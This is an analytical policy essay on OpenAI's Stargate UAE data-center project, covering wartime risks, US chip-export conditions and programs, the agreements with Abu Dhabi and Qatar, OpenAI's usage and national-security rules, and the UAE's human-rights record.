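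Two months later the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces, and in March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map of its supposed location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight."

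In September, The Straits Times published Reuters' account of this, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Two of Reuters' sources confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. The location was not public before. It is a risky place for a $30 billion project, which can no longer be moved.

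Work continued despite the fighting. State-backed companies took steps to protect the workers at the height of the war, the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية reported in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The schedule slipped by a few months. By June, the target was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

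On December 8, Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that they were entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and equipment before use. Epoch AI's projection that the buildings would be operating by December 1 was slightly too early. The original promise was for 200 megawatts to go live in 2026, which left about three weeks. Even if G42 misses that deadline, finishing the buildings so close to it during a war is impressive.

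### The plan to spread the campus out

According to Reuters, the UAE is redesigning the campus. Four of Reuters' six sources said the campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of one ten-square-mile site. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground, and perhaps storing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and northeast. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming, and probably blast-resistant concrete and more backup power.

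All of the sources were anonymous, and Reuters couldn't establish how close the UAE was to a final plan or how the plan would affect costs and timing. G42 said that work was "progressing as planned" and that it continually reviews the details for security, but it didn't deny the redesign. OpenAI said it was making good progress and didn't address the redesign.

Reuters' sources expected the UAE to keep the first phase at its current site, with some added protection, and disperse only the rest of the campus. The owners' announcement of finished buildings three months later was about the first phase, so it doesn't contradict the Reuters report.

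The scope of "the first phase" is unclear. Reuters uses the term for all of Stargate UAE, in which case the full gigawatt stays near the air base and the other four gigawatts move. But a photo caption in *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) describes the first phase as already complete, which can only mean the 200 megawatts. If Reuters' sources also meant only those 200 megawatts, most of Stargate UAE could move too. Khazna's preparations for "the next phase" don't settle this, since that phase could be near the air base or elsewhere.

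Governments usually want data centers at home so that their data stays under their own law, but the war has shown that data kept in the UAE is also within range of Iranian missiles. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, six months after the attacks. If every UAE agency depended on one campus, a single successful attack could seriously damage public services, so spreading the sites out makes sense even if it costs more.

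### Who will use the capacity?

The people behind the project have described its users in at least three ways. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said it would let "every UAE government agency and commercial institution" connect its data to the most advanced models. The U.S. Department of Commerce called the wider campus a regional platform whose computing is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". (Hyperscalers are companies that run the largest clouds, such as Microsoft and Amazon.) OpenAI wrote that Stargate UAE could serve people within 2,000 miles, "reaching up to half the world's population".

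Ellison's description and the Commerce Department's are compatible. A ministry in Abu Dhabi can use the site, but it would be a customer of an American company or another approved provider. The UAE pays for the buildings but doesn't get free use of the computers in them.

The claim about half the world looks too high, because a circle of 2,000 miles around Abu Dhabi takes in most of India, Pakistan and the Middle East but leaves out eastern China, Southeast Asia and most of Europe. More importantly, the circle only shows where a signal would arrive quickly. A signal crosses 2,000 miles of cable in a few hundredths of a second, while a chatbot often takes several seconds to answer, so most users would barely notice the shorter delay. People in Karachi or Nairobi can already use ChatGPT from data centers farther away, but the price limits many of them, and a closer data center doesn't lower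 it by itself.

Still, most of the capacity is probably for people outside the UAE. The full cluster would have the computing power of about two million H100 chips, or roughly one for every five or six of the country's around 11 million residents. That is far more than residents and the government could plausibly need at today's levels of use. In April 2026 the government announced that it aims to apply AI agents in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years, but even that would be unlikely to use the full capacity.

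The rest could go to OpenAI's own research or to its customers in other countries. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that Peng Xiao has presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE, but notes that G42's announcement named no overseas customers. None of the partners has published how the capacity will be divided.

Who gets to use the site's computing affects whether the project helps keep the promise to benefit everyone. If the site mainly adds to OpenAI's worldwide supply, the UAE is in effect helping to pay for computing that people everywhere use, which fits Altman's argument for building data centers around the world. If the UAE's agencies and companies get priority, the benefit is mostly national. The only public evidence about how the computing will be shared is what the partners have said they intend.

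### Did every resident get ChatGPT Plus?

Probably the best-known claim about the deal is that everyone in the UAE would get ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month version, for free. The claim dates from the day of the launch, when Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that the UAE would secure Plus subscriptions for its entire population. Two days later, the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog attributed a slightly different claim to OpenAI, that an "enhanced version of ChatGPT" would be free nationwide.

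In its own announcement, OpenAI says the UAE will be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", so that everyone there can use the company's tools, but it doesn't mention Plus or a free subscription. The launch statement on the president's website doesn't mention ChatGPT.

OpenAI may have told reporters more than it wrote down, since two outlets published similar claims. But OpenAI specified who would get ChatGPT Plus in Malta, for how long and on what condition, and its UAE announcement includes none of these details. The claim should therefore count as unconfirmed, and it isn't evidence that UAE residents received Plus.

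Without the free subscriptions, it is hard to see what "enabling" ChatGPT added for ordinary people, who could already use the free version. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) links to a ranking that puts the UAE first in the world for AI use, at 70.1% of working-age people. One could defend OpenAI's choice of the UAE as its first partner by pointing to the country's spare money and energy, but not by claiming that its people lagged in using AI.

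### The Abu Dhabi agreements of November 2026

On November 2, 2026, Altman met Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, who then watched the signing of four agreements. Most public information about the agreements comes from the UAE's state news agency, whose text Gulf News published.

The most interesting project is the Machine-Readable Government initiative with the Abu Dhabi government. The government translates some of its policies and regulations into a form that software can process. When someone applies for a permit or certificate, an AI system checks the application against those rules and shows an official the rule behind each part of its assessment. The official makes the final decision. The first pilot covers food imports and is already in use (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*).

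This seems like a sensible use of AI. Checking import forms is dull work with clear rules, and an official who can see the rule can catch a mistake. But this safeguard depends on officials looking, and people who approve hundreds of correct assessments tend to stop checking. The same method would also work for permits that are more political, which matters more given the UAE's human-rights record.

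The other three agreements are with state-backed companies:

- ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, will use OpenAI's models across its operations, including in investment and commercial decisions. G42 is a party to this agreement through a subsidiary, Inception42.
- Mubadala will use AI to analyze investments, find opportunities and assess risk, also with Inception42.
- Inception42 itself signed a five-year agreement with OpenAI to spread the use of its models in government, business and education across the UAE. They will build products for large organizations together, and Inception42 will supply consulting.

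These go well beyond the memorandum with Chile, which commits nobody to buy anything. They have named customers, a five-year term and a system in daily use, although the published text gives no prices. The ADNOC and government projects run OpenAI's models on computers inside the UAE. The food-import pilot was working in November, when Stargate UAE wasn't, so the pilot must be using another data center. A government that mainly wants its data processed inside the country evidently doesn't need a gigawatt campus.

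Altman said at the signing that Abu Dhabi and the UAE were setting a standard "to make sure the benefits of AI reach everyone". The direct customers are a government, an oil company, a sovereign fund and a G42 subsidiary. Residents may gain from faster permits and from the education work, which is still undefined, but none of the four agreements contains a specific commitment to them.

### UAE money in OpenAI

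The UAE is an investor in OpenAI as well as a customer. Mubadala and G42 were the founding partners of MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. MGX took part in OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024 and was one of the four initial investors in the American Stargate project, with OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

There may be more to come. The day after the Abu Dhabi signings, Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, wrote that funds in the region were reportedly discussing a part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Nobody has announced a deal. (If Mubadala is among those funds, it could in principle ask an OpenAI model whether to invest in OpenAI.)

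The objection is that OpenAI has to be able to refuse a government customer. UAE officials reportedly hoped that the version of ChatGPT for the government's own use would take the monarchy's side. The official responsible for the UAE's national security also controls the company that houses OpenAI's computers and helps sell its products, and he chairs a fund that owns OpenAI shares. If the government pressed for a ChatGPT that favored the monarchy, refusing could put the computers, the sales and the next investment at risk together. This looks like the kind of conflict of interest that OpenAI's Charter promises to minimize, a conflict among its stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit.

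In their public statements about these deals, OpenAI and G42 talk about shared values but don't discuss the overlap. Xiao said in 2025 that G42 was working with institutions that "share our belief in responsible innovation". Altman spoke in November 2026 of a "shared commitment to safety, accessibility and responsible innovation". In these remarks, neither explained what happens when the partners disagree.

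OpenAI could more convincingly point out that MGX is a minority investor and that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company. The dependence is also mutual, because G42 needs American chips and OpenAI's models, and MGX would lose money if it damaged OpenAI. An open threat from Abu Dhabi therefore seems unlikely.

I find this only partly reassuring. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of capital, and few investors can provide as much as Gulf funds can. Its managers can tell which decisions would make the next round harder to raise without anyone threatening them. Outsiders would have trouble detecting that kind of influence, because it would mostly consist of OpenAI not refusing requests it otherwise would have refused.

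## What does the United States require of partner countries?

Nvidia needs an export license to ship chips to Stargate UAE. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licenses, which permit companies to send controlled goods to foreign buyers. Most of Nvidia's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, but American law still covers them because the designs and much of the manufacturing equipment are American. Even if OpenAI and a foreign government agree on everything else about a data center, the US government must still approve the chip exports, and it can attach conditions to its approval.

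Not every country deal needs a license. The rules depend on where the chips are going and who is buying them, and many partnerships involve no chips. For example, Malta's residents and Estonia's students can use ChatGPT from existing data centers. The US government has the most say over countries that want AI hardware at home, even though they usually want it there to gain control.

### From country tiers to one deal at a time

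In October 2023, the Biden administration began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to most of the Middle East, including the UAE and Qatar. In January 2025, in its last days in office, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies would have faced few limits, China and other countries under American arms embargoes would have received almost nothing, and the rest, including the UAE, would have had their imports capped. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and began negotiating with governments one at a time. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that the government never enforced the tiers.

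The same document contains the rule in force now. It keeps the existing license requirements and adds two more.

One addition is about customers. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will supply "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The duty continues after delivery, so a center that later takes on such a customer needs a license too. Centers that already have one must obtain a license within 90 days or face future export restrictions. (There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.)

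Exporters now also need a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to buyers who could not have obtained them directly. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file reports.

Under this exemption, an American company can now equip a data center in Singapore, one of OpenAI's partners, without a license, while a Singaporean company buying the same chips has to apply for one. A government that wants a data center quickly therefore has a reason to let the American company own the computers, even if it would have preferred a local owner.

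### What the UAE agreed to

Most public information about the UAE's terms comes from short official statements and news reports. The main statement on the chips, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* (November 2025), announced approvals for G42 and for Humain, a Saudi AI company. In the table, "published" marks conditions stated by the US government itself, and "reported" marks those described by the press or the companies.

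| Condition | Status | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Security and reporting duties | Published in outline | G42 must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS monitors whether it does |
| Exact security standards | Unknown | Commerce has named the subjects they cover but not the standards |
| Who may use the computing | Published in outline | Commerce reserves the wider campus for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers |
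| How the UAE divides the chips | Reported | About a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies |
| Distance from Chinese suppliers | Reported | G42 has promised to phase out Chinese hardware |
| Investment in the United States | Published in outline | The UAE backs American data centers at least as large as its own; the press describes this as dollar for dollar |

The security duties became slightly clearer a year later, when the Commerce Department (2026) announced its agreement with Qatar. It said that earlier deals in the region also contained rigorous security requirements, and that those in the new agreement include physical access, remote access and "Know Your Customer" checks. If the UAE's requirements are similar, G42 has to control who enters the buildings and who logs in remotely, and verify who its customers are.

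G42's promise about Chinese suppliers predates its data center deal with OpenAI. Peng Xiao, its chief executive, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. The 2025 statement on the chips doesn't mention suppliers. The White House said in its May 2025 announcement of the wider agreement that the UAE would bring its national security regulations closer to America's and guard against diversion. G42 probably had to cut ties with Chinese suppliers before negotiations about large numbers of chips could start.

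Reciprocal investment is the most unusual condition. Export controls normally restrict who can get a technology, but here the buyer also has to pay for more of it in the seller's country. According to the White House, the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. The deal therefore can't by itself shift the balance of computing power toward the Gulf. If the dollar-for-dollar version of the condition and Epoch AI's cost estimate are both right, the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE would come with about $38 billion for data centers in the United States.

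That $38 billion would be an investment, so the UAE's funds would own part of what they paid for and could profit from it. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX was already an investor in the American Stargate project in January 2025, so the UAE might have invested some of the money anyway. The same condition would be much harder for a country with no sovereign wealth fund to meet, because it would have to find roughly twice the capital for each data center. Requiring reciprocal investment everywhere would limit large AI projects to countries that are already rich.

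### How far 35,000 chips go

In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s, the Nvidia chips planned for Stargate UAE. Press estimates put their value at about $1 billion, though the department gave no figure.

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a research organization in Washington, wrote in a January 2026 memo that one gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips. That is about 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment. At that rate, 35,000 chips need about 70 megawatts, or 35% of the 200 megawatts in the first two buildings. Filling both buildings would take about 100,000 chips.

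Calculating from Epoch AI's figures gives the same share. Epoch AI expects the two buildings to hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s. By its measure, a GB300 has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100, so the buildings would need about 101,000 GB300s, and 35,000 is 35% of that number.

This estimate rests on three assumptions:

- G42 can buy the full 35,000. Commerce wrote that "both companies" were receiving approvals for up to 35,000, which could mean 35,000 each or 35,000 between them. If the two companies split the total evenly, G42's share would fill only 17.5% of the 200 megawatts.
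- All of G42's chips go to Stargate UAE. G42 has other data centers, so some of them may not.
- Commerce counted single processors. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two of them, and if Commerce counted modules, the share doubles to 70%. The price points the other way, since $1 billion divided by 35,000 is about $29,000, which is closer to the cost of one processor than two.

Under any of these readings, the approval was too small to fill the first phase, let alone the full gigawatt. Soliman also called the approval modest, and thought it mattered mostly because it set up a legal route for much larger sales.

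The November approval is also small compared with the allowances reported in the press. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with 100,000 of them for G42. Epoch AI interprets the reported agreements as allowing G42, Oracle or the two together to acquire 100,000 a year. The November approval covered about a third of that 100,000, and the full amount would almost exactly fill the first two buildings.

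At 100,000 chips a year, filling all of Stargate UAE would take five years, but Epoch AI's median estimate is that it will be finished in January 2028. That date is possible if American companies bring in chips under their own, larger part of the allowance. Newer chips would also help, because each tends to draw more power, so it takes fewer to fill a building.

An allowance caps how many chips can be exported, but the chips still need a license before they can ship. By approving chips in batches, the US government can check whether the security measures work and the American investments arrive before it approves the next batch. This gives it far more influence over the UAE than approving everything in May 2025 would have. However, the UAE has to build expensive buildings before it knows when it can fill them. Soliman argued for a fixed timeline between approval and delivery because of this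 uncertainty, and because chips lose much of their value once the next generation is out.

### Qatar's agreement

Qatar isn't on OpenAI's January list of partners, and its agreement of November 23, 2026 is with the US government alone. It shows what Washington asks for when no developer's program is involved. The Commerce Department published these terms:

- Through 2028, Commerce will authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar.
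- Up to 100,000 of them are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company.
- Up to 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate.
- The security requirements cover physical access, remote access and checks on customers, and BIS will monitor compliance.

The allotment for QAI, Qatar's own company, is almost three times what the November 2025 approval allowed G42 to buy. QAI also gets a third of Qatar's total, while G42 reportedly gets a fifth of the UAE's. Most of the chips in both countries go to American companies, so the largest operators of AI hardware in the Gulf would be American, even where the government is paying for the buildings.

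If the chips were similar to GB300s, 300,000 would need about 600 megawatts, but they are probably more powerful than GB300s. Commerce values the exports at "tens of billions of dollars", which means at least $20 billion, or about $67,000 per chip. That is more than twice the price implied by the earlier approval. Commerce may be counting whole systems, with servers and networking, or expecting Qatar to buy newer chips that cost more.

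Commerce doesn't list reciprocal investment among the terms. It does mention a broader economic partnership that President Trump agreed to with Qatar in May 2025. Commerce values that partnership at $1.2 trillion or more and says it includes some direct investment in the United States. Qatar may have made undisclosed promises about American data centers, or the US government may consider the larger partnership sufficient. Either way, the UAE's matching condition doesn't seem to be a standard clause.

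### The American SI Exports Program

The American SI Exports Program is meant to find buyers for American technology, whereas agreements like those with the UAE and Qatar let particular buyers have chips. It began as the American AI Exports Program, under an executive order from President Trump, and was renamed after the administration replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in September 2026. According to the call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026), the aim is to extend American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries.

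The product is a "full-stack" package, which has to include all five layers of an AI system:

1. Hardware, such as chips, servers, networking and cloud services.
2. Systems for collecting, preparing and labeling data.
3. AI models.
4. Security for the models and systems.
5. Applications for a particular use, such as health care, education or government administration.

For a hospital system, that might mean data center computing, software that organizes patient records, a language model, cybersecurity and the application doctors use. The companies must be able to supply all of these, but a buyer can choose to take only some.

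In the program's first stage, companies form a consortium. One "anchor member", which must be an American company, submits the bid and deals with the government. The consortium names at least one country or region it wants to sell to, though it doesn't need a customer yet.

Commerce then checks where the package comes from. It presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the hardware, by value, was made in the United States. The AI model's owner normally has to be at least 51% American as well. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can qualify if an American company adapts, secures and supports it, as long as the developer isn't from a "country of concern" such as China. Companies from those countries can't take part, even as subcontractors.

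In exceptional cases, Commerce can let a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" provide the AI models or most of the hardware, but only in a package for its own country. A country with a good language model of its own could in principle have that model at the center of an American package, but the Secretary of Commerce would first have to decide that this advances the US national interest.

Every package has to pass that test. Commerce considers a bid stronger if the target country is choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. Poor countries that China is courting may therefore get more attention than equally poor countries that it isn't. This is an odd way to decide where help goes first for a developer that has promised to benefit everyone, although a company can still sell abroad outside the program.

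The first round drew 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce named the first 33 consortia on November 16, although its own timetable called for decisions on the last applications by about late September. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described earlier delays and some confusion in the rollout.

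The 33 consortia get a place on a "menu" that American commercial diplomats show to foreign governments and companies. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) lists the other benefits as priority in meetings between governments, faster reviews of export licenses and priority referrals for federal financing. The Commerce Department's *AI Consortia* page promises "priority access to federal financing". Under the call for proposals, however, Commerce only passes requests along quickly, and each lending agency still applies its own standards. Designation doesn't guarantee a license or a loan, and foreign buyers can choose another supplier.

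A second phase, for "on-demand" consortia, opened to applications on November 30. Companies can now ask for support with a single deal and don't have to offer all five layers. This looks more useful for most of the agreements OpenAI has signed, since a ministry that wants training for its staff doesn't need all five.

### OpenAI as an anchor partner

OpenAI calls itself "an anchor partner" of the program in its announcement about Chile, which it published the day after Commerce named the 33 consortia. The Federal Register notice uses the term "anchor member". If the two terms mean the same thing, OpenAI leads one of the consortia, speaks for it in Washington and has told Commerce that it can manage delivery in several countries.

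OpenAI probably benefits most from the introductions. American diplomats will now recommend an OpenAI-led package in countries where the company may have no staff. Faster license reviews would help with data centers, but Chile's memorandum includes no chips, so the support there must be mostly diplomatic.

The status gives the partner government some reassurance that US agencies have looked at the package and approve of it. It also means that the company selling the package has the backing of a foreign government. A minister who would readily turn down a software supplier may hesitate if the American embassy is interested in the decision, particularly if the country wants something else from Washington, such as lower tariffs.

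### Two opposite complaints

Some critics think the terms are too weak to protect American security. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said in May 2025 that there was no clarity about how the UAE and Saudi Arabia would keep the chips out of Chinese hands. Soliman favors the exports, but when he wrote about the approvals eight months later, he described the security requirements as a vague mandate. He wanted the government to publish them so that companies would know what to invest in and every partner would work to the same standard.

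Theft of the chips seems a smaller danger than remote use. A rack of GB300s weighs more than a ton, and OpenAI and Oracle, which operate the site, would notice if one disappeared. Renting the chips is easier. A Chinese company could set up a firm in a third country, buy computing time through it and train a model from Beijing. The checks on customers are supposed to prevent this, but the public knows less about them than about any other part of the terms.

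The administration seems to share the concern. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access a year after the UAE and Saudi approvals. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. The critics can fairly say that this gap was open while the government was approving exports. But G42 and Humain already had their own conditions, and the new rule applies the restriction on Chinese customers to data centers everywhere. The critics' case is weaker than it was in 2025, though outsiders can't tell how much weaker without the text of the security terms.

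The opposite complaint is that the terms serve American dominance and do little for partners. The administration has been open about seeking dominance. The executive order behind the exports program, as quoted by CyberScoop, aims to have American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide and to "secure our continued technological dominance". Commerce justified the UAE approval in similar terms. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, which supports the program, suggests that diplomatic support for it may include "dissuading burdensome foreign regulation". American diplomats could then promote a package to a country while arguing against the laws meant to govern it.

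In its commentary on the program, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, takes partners' fears seriously without opposing American exports. It argues that reassurances from the US government won't be enough and that the program should support technical protections. Its main example is confidential computing, which keeps data sealed off while a computer works on it, so a government can use an AI model on sensitive records without the cloud company seeing them. At least two American cloud companies already offer this in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa, but at a premium that some governments can't afford. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, would add tools that let partner countries test American AI systems themselves.

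These ideas are good but address only part of the fear. Confidential computing can stop an American company from reading a ministry's files, but the US government could still refuse the next license. BIS says the consequences for countries that tolerate evasion of its new rule could include further license requirements and import restrictions, so a government that depends on American chips has to stay on good terms with Washington.

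The administration argues that someone will supply the world's AI, and that everyone is better off if the supplier isn't China. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, said in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that America's leadership in AI "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies". The agency also says other countries can trust the American systems. The argument has some merit, because a country that can't build frontier AI has to depend on someone, and Abu Dhabi's leaders evidently preferred to depend on the United States. But it only shows that American AI is better for partners than Chinese AI, and the terms could still be much better.

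In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn that the program could approve deals that companies would have made anyway, when it should be a tool of economic statecraft. OpenAI's case gives this some support, since the company had been signing up governments for well over a year before Commerce chose any consortium. If that is typical, the program adds government backing to existing sales campaigns and changes little about which countries get AI.

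The two main complaints mostly call for different remedies. Stricter checks on customers make it harder for Chinese companies to rent the chips, but also give the partner less say over its own data center. Publishing the security terms would help with both complaints, because outside experts could look for gaps and partner governments could see what they were agreeing to. But it would not fix a large omission, which is that none of the conditions in Commerce's statements on the 2025 approvals and the Qatar agreement concerns how a partner government may use AI on its own residents.

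## What may a partner government not do with the AI?

Any limits on how a partner government uses AI on its own residents have to come from its own law or from OpenAI. OpenAI has usage policies for everyone and additional principles for police, military and intelligence work. These rules prohibit much of what a repressive government might want to do. But OpenAI would often struggle to detect a breach, and it has published little about how it would respond to one.

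### Rules for every government customer

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on November 20, bind a ministry just as they bind a student or a bank. Several of the bans matter mainly to governments. Customers may not use OpenAI's services to:

- build facial recognition databases without people's consent, or identify people in public spaces in real time from their physical traits
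- score or profile people by their social behavior or personal traits
- predict whether someone will commit a crime purely from personal traits or a profile
- interfere with elections or with people's exercise of their human rights
- automate high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as migration, education and essential government services

A government also needs OpenAI's approval before it uses the services for national security, intelligence or law enforcement. The mention of law enforcement seems to be new. ConductAtlas' *Usage policies*, a summary of the October 2025 version, lists only national security and intelligence.

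OpenAI may let a particular partner do something that the policies otherwise prohibit, after considering who the partner is, what it wants to do and which safeguards it offers. OpenAI doesn't list the restrictions it is willing to waive or promise to announce the exceptions it grants, so a government could have permission for something the public rules forbid without its residents finding out.

The red-line principles in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its document on model behavior, rule out persecution and mass surveillance. OpenAI confirmed in February 2026 that these principles also apply to OpenAI for Countries.

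The program also has its own statement of principles. OpenAI linked to it from the launch page on September 12, 2025, describing it only as more detail on the principles that guide the work. Neither the usage policies nor the 2026 principles for national security mention it, so a ministry checking what it may do would probably look to those newer rules. The launch page lists preventing governments from using AI "to amass control" as an aim, but attaches no procedure or penalty to that aim.

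### Rules for police, military and intelligence work

OpenAI published its *Principles for National Security Partnerships* on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the announcement, applies them to current and future partnerships in national security and law enforcement. That includes its work with the US Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called. In the principles, OpenAI names three kinds of use that it will not support:

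- Mass domestic surveillance. This covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring of people within a government's jurisdiction. It also covers inferring sensitive traits to disadvantage people, retaliating against them for the lawful exercise of rights, and fabricating evidence.
- High-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment and accountability. AI may not, for example, determine by itself that someone meets the legal standard for arrest. The same rule applies to the use of force.
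- Evading legal obligations, oversight or accountability. OpenAI includes war crimes and other gross violations of human rights here, along with getting around elections, audits and required approvals.

A partner can still use the models in intelligence work, in offensive military operations and to help choose targets, though OpenAI promises closer scrutiny of that last use. People can exercise human judgment by setting conditions in advance, such as the type of target, the area and the time limit, rather than deciding on every action.

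The surveillance rule depends heavily on what "lawful" means. Its ban on retaliating against the lawful exercise of rights limits a government whose laws protect its critics, but if peaceful criticism is a crime, the police can answer that the critic broke the law and that they had authority to investigate. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it means the partner's own law or international human rights law. Its refusal to support gross violations of human rights suggests an international standard, at least for the worst abuses.

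| Rules | Which government uses they cover | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policies | All uses of OpenAI's services, including schools and permits | Case by case, for an approved partner and use |
| National security principles | National security and law enforcement | None stated |
| Red-line principles | All deployments of OpenAI's models | None stated |

A country that signs up only for ChatGPT in schools doesn't have to meet the national security principles. If its police later want to use the same models, they need OpenAI's approval and have to follow all three sets of rules.

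### Allies that do not "fit neatly"

OpenAI writes that it prioritizes partners who share its values and will use its technology lawfully, accountably and for the benefit of their populations. It expects to work mainly with the United States and its allies, because authoritarian states could otherwise gain an advantage. It adds that some important US allies or partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework".

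For these countries, OpenAI will consider strategic alignment but won't decide on that alone. It will also consider democratic governance, individual rights, human rights, meaningful oversight, the strength of the country's legal and accountability frameworks, and the risks of the particular deployment. It doesn't rank these factors or set a minimum for any, so a partner could do badly on nearly all of them and still qualify if the deployment seemed safe enough.

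The passage's description fits the UAE, though the passage doesn't name it. The Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026) notes that the United States has designated the monarchy a "major defense partner".

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI distinguishes between partner governments in practice. When it published the principles, it listed the governments that had recently joined its program of trusted access for cyber defense: Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands. All are democracies, and the UAE is not among them. But the list covers only one month's partnerships, and it doesn't show that OpenAI turned down an application from the UAE.

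The selection test is also part of the national security principles, so it doesn't cover ordinary country deals. OpenAI could sign up Abu Dhabi's food authority or schools without asking how the UAE treats dissidents.

### The UAE's record

Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* describes a "zero-tolerance policy" toward criticism of the government, which the authorities enforce through surveillance at home and abroad. Citizens and residents have gone to prison for social media posts. In March 2025, two months before the launch of Stargate UAE, a court upheld the convictions of 53 human rights defenders and dissidents from a single mass trial. Of these, 43 are serving life sentences. Ahmed Mansoor, the best known of the 53 abroad, got 15 years. (Mansoor is a member of a Human Rights Watch advisory committee, so the organization has a personal connection to the case.)

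The UAE authorities also pursue critics abroad. In January 2025 they designated 11 dissidents and relatives as terrorists, along with eight British companies linked to them, citing alleged ties to the Muslim Brotherhood. Anyone in the UAE who communicates with these people risks life in prison. That month Lebanon deported the poet Abdulrahman Youssef al-Qardawi to the UAE over a social media post that criticized the UAE and two other governments. According to Human Rights Watch, the UAE has not disclosed where it is holding him.

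Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; United Arab Emirates 2025* also calls the mass trial unfair, and reports enforced disappearances and arbitrary detention of political opponents. The US State Department's *2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* lists credible reports of disappearances and censorship, and finds that the government took no credible steps to punish the officials responsible. The American report is especially strong evidence because the US government has good reason to understate abuses by a close partner.

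Computer Weekly's *Autocratic UAE gets democratic artificial intelligence* cites the advocacy group Freedom House, which ranks the UAE among the worst countries in the world for political rights and finds that it has no independent judiciary. The article also cites a report for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, which found that the administration is exceptionally competent and that material gains have been so large that most people accept the ruling families' right to govern. The same report found that technology has helped make the security services omnipresent.

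OpenAI, G42 and the governments of Abu Dhabi and Dubai would not comment to Computer Weekly. The closest thing to a defense is *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026), an editorial in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National. It argues that the city is showing how advanced technology and reliable government can reinforce each other. The editorial may be right about permits, but it doesn't address the complaints about prisoners.

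### Checking permits

The usage policies apply to Abu Dhabi's food-import pilot because the pilot is ordinary administration. The policies require human review for high-stakes actions, and the pilot seems to comply because officials make the final decisions.

OpenAI's national security principles require judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". That requirement doesn't apply to a permit office, where the usage policies ask only for "human review", so an official who approves every assessment within two seconds might well comply.

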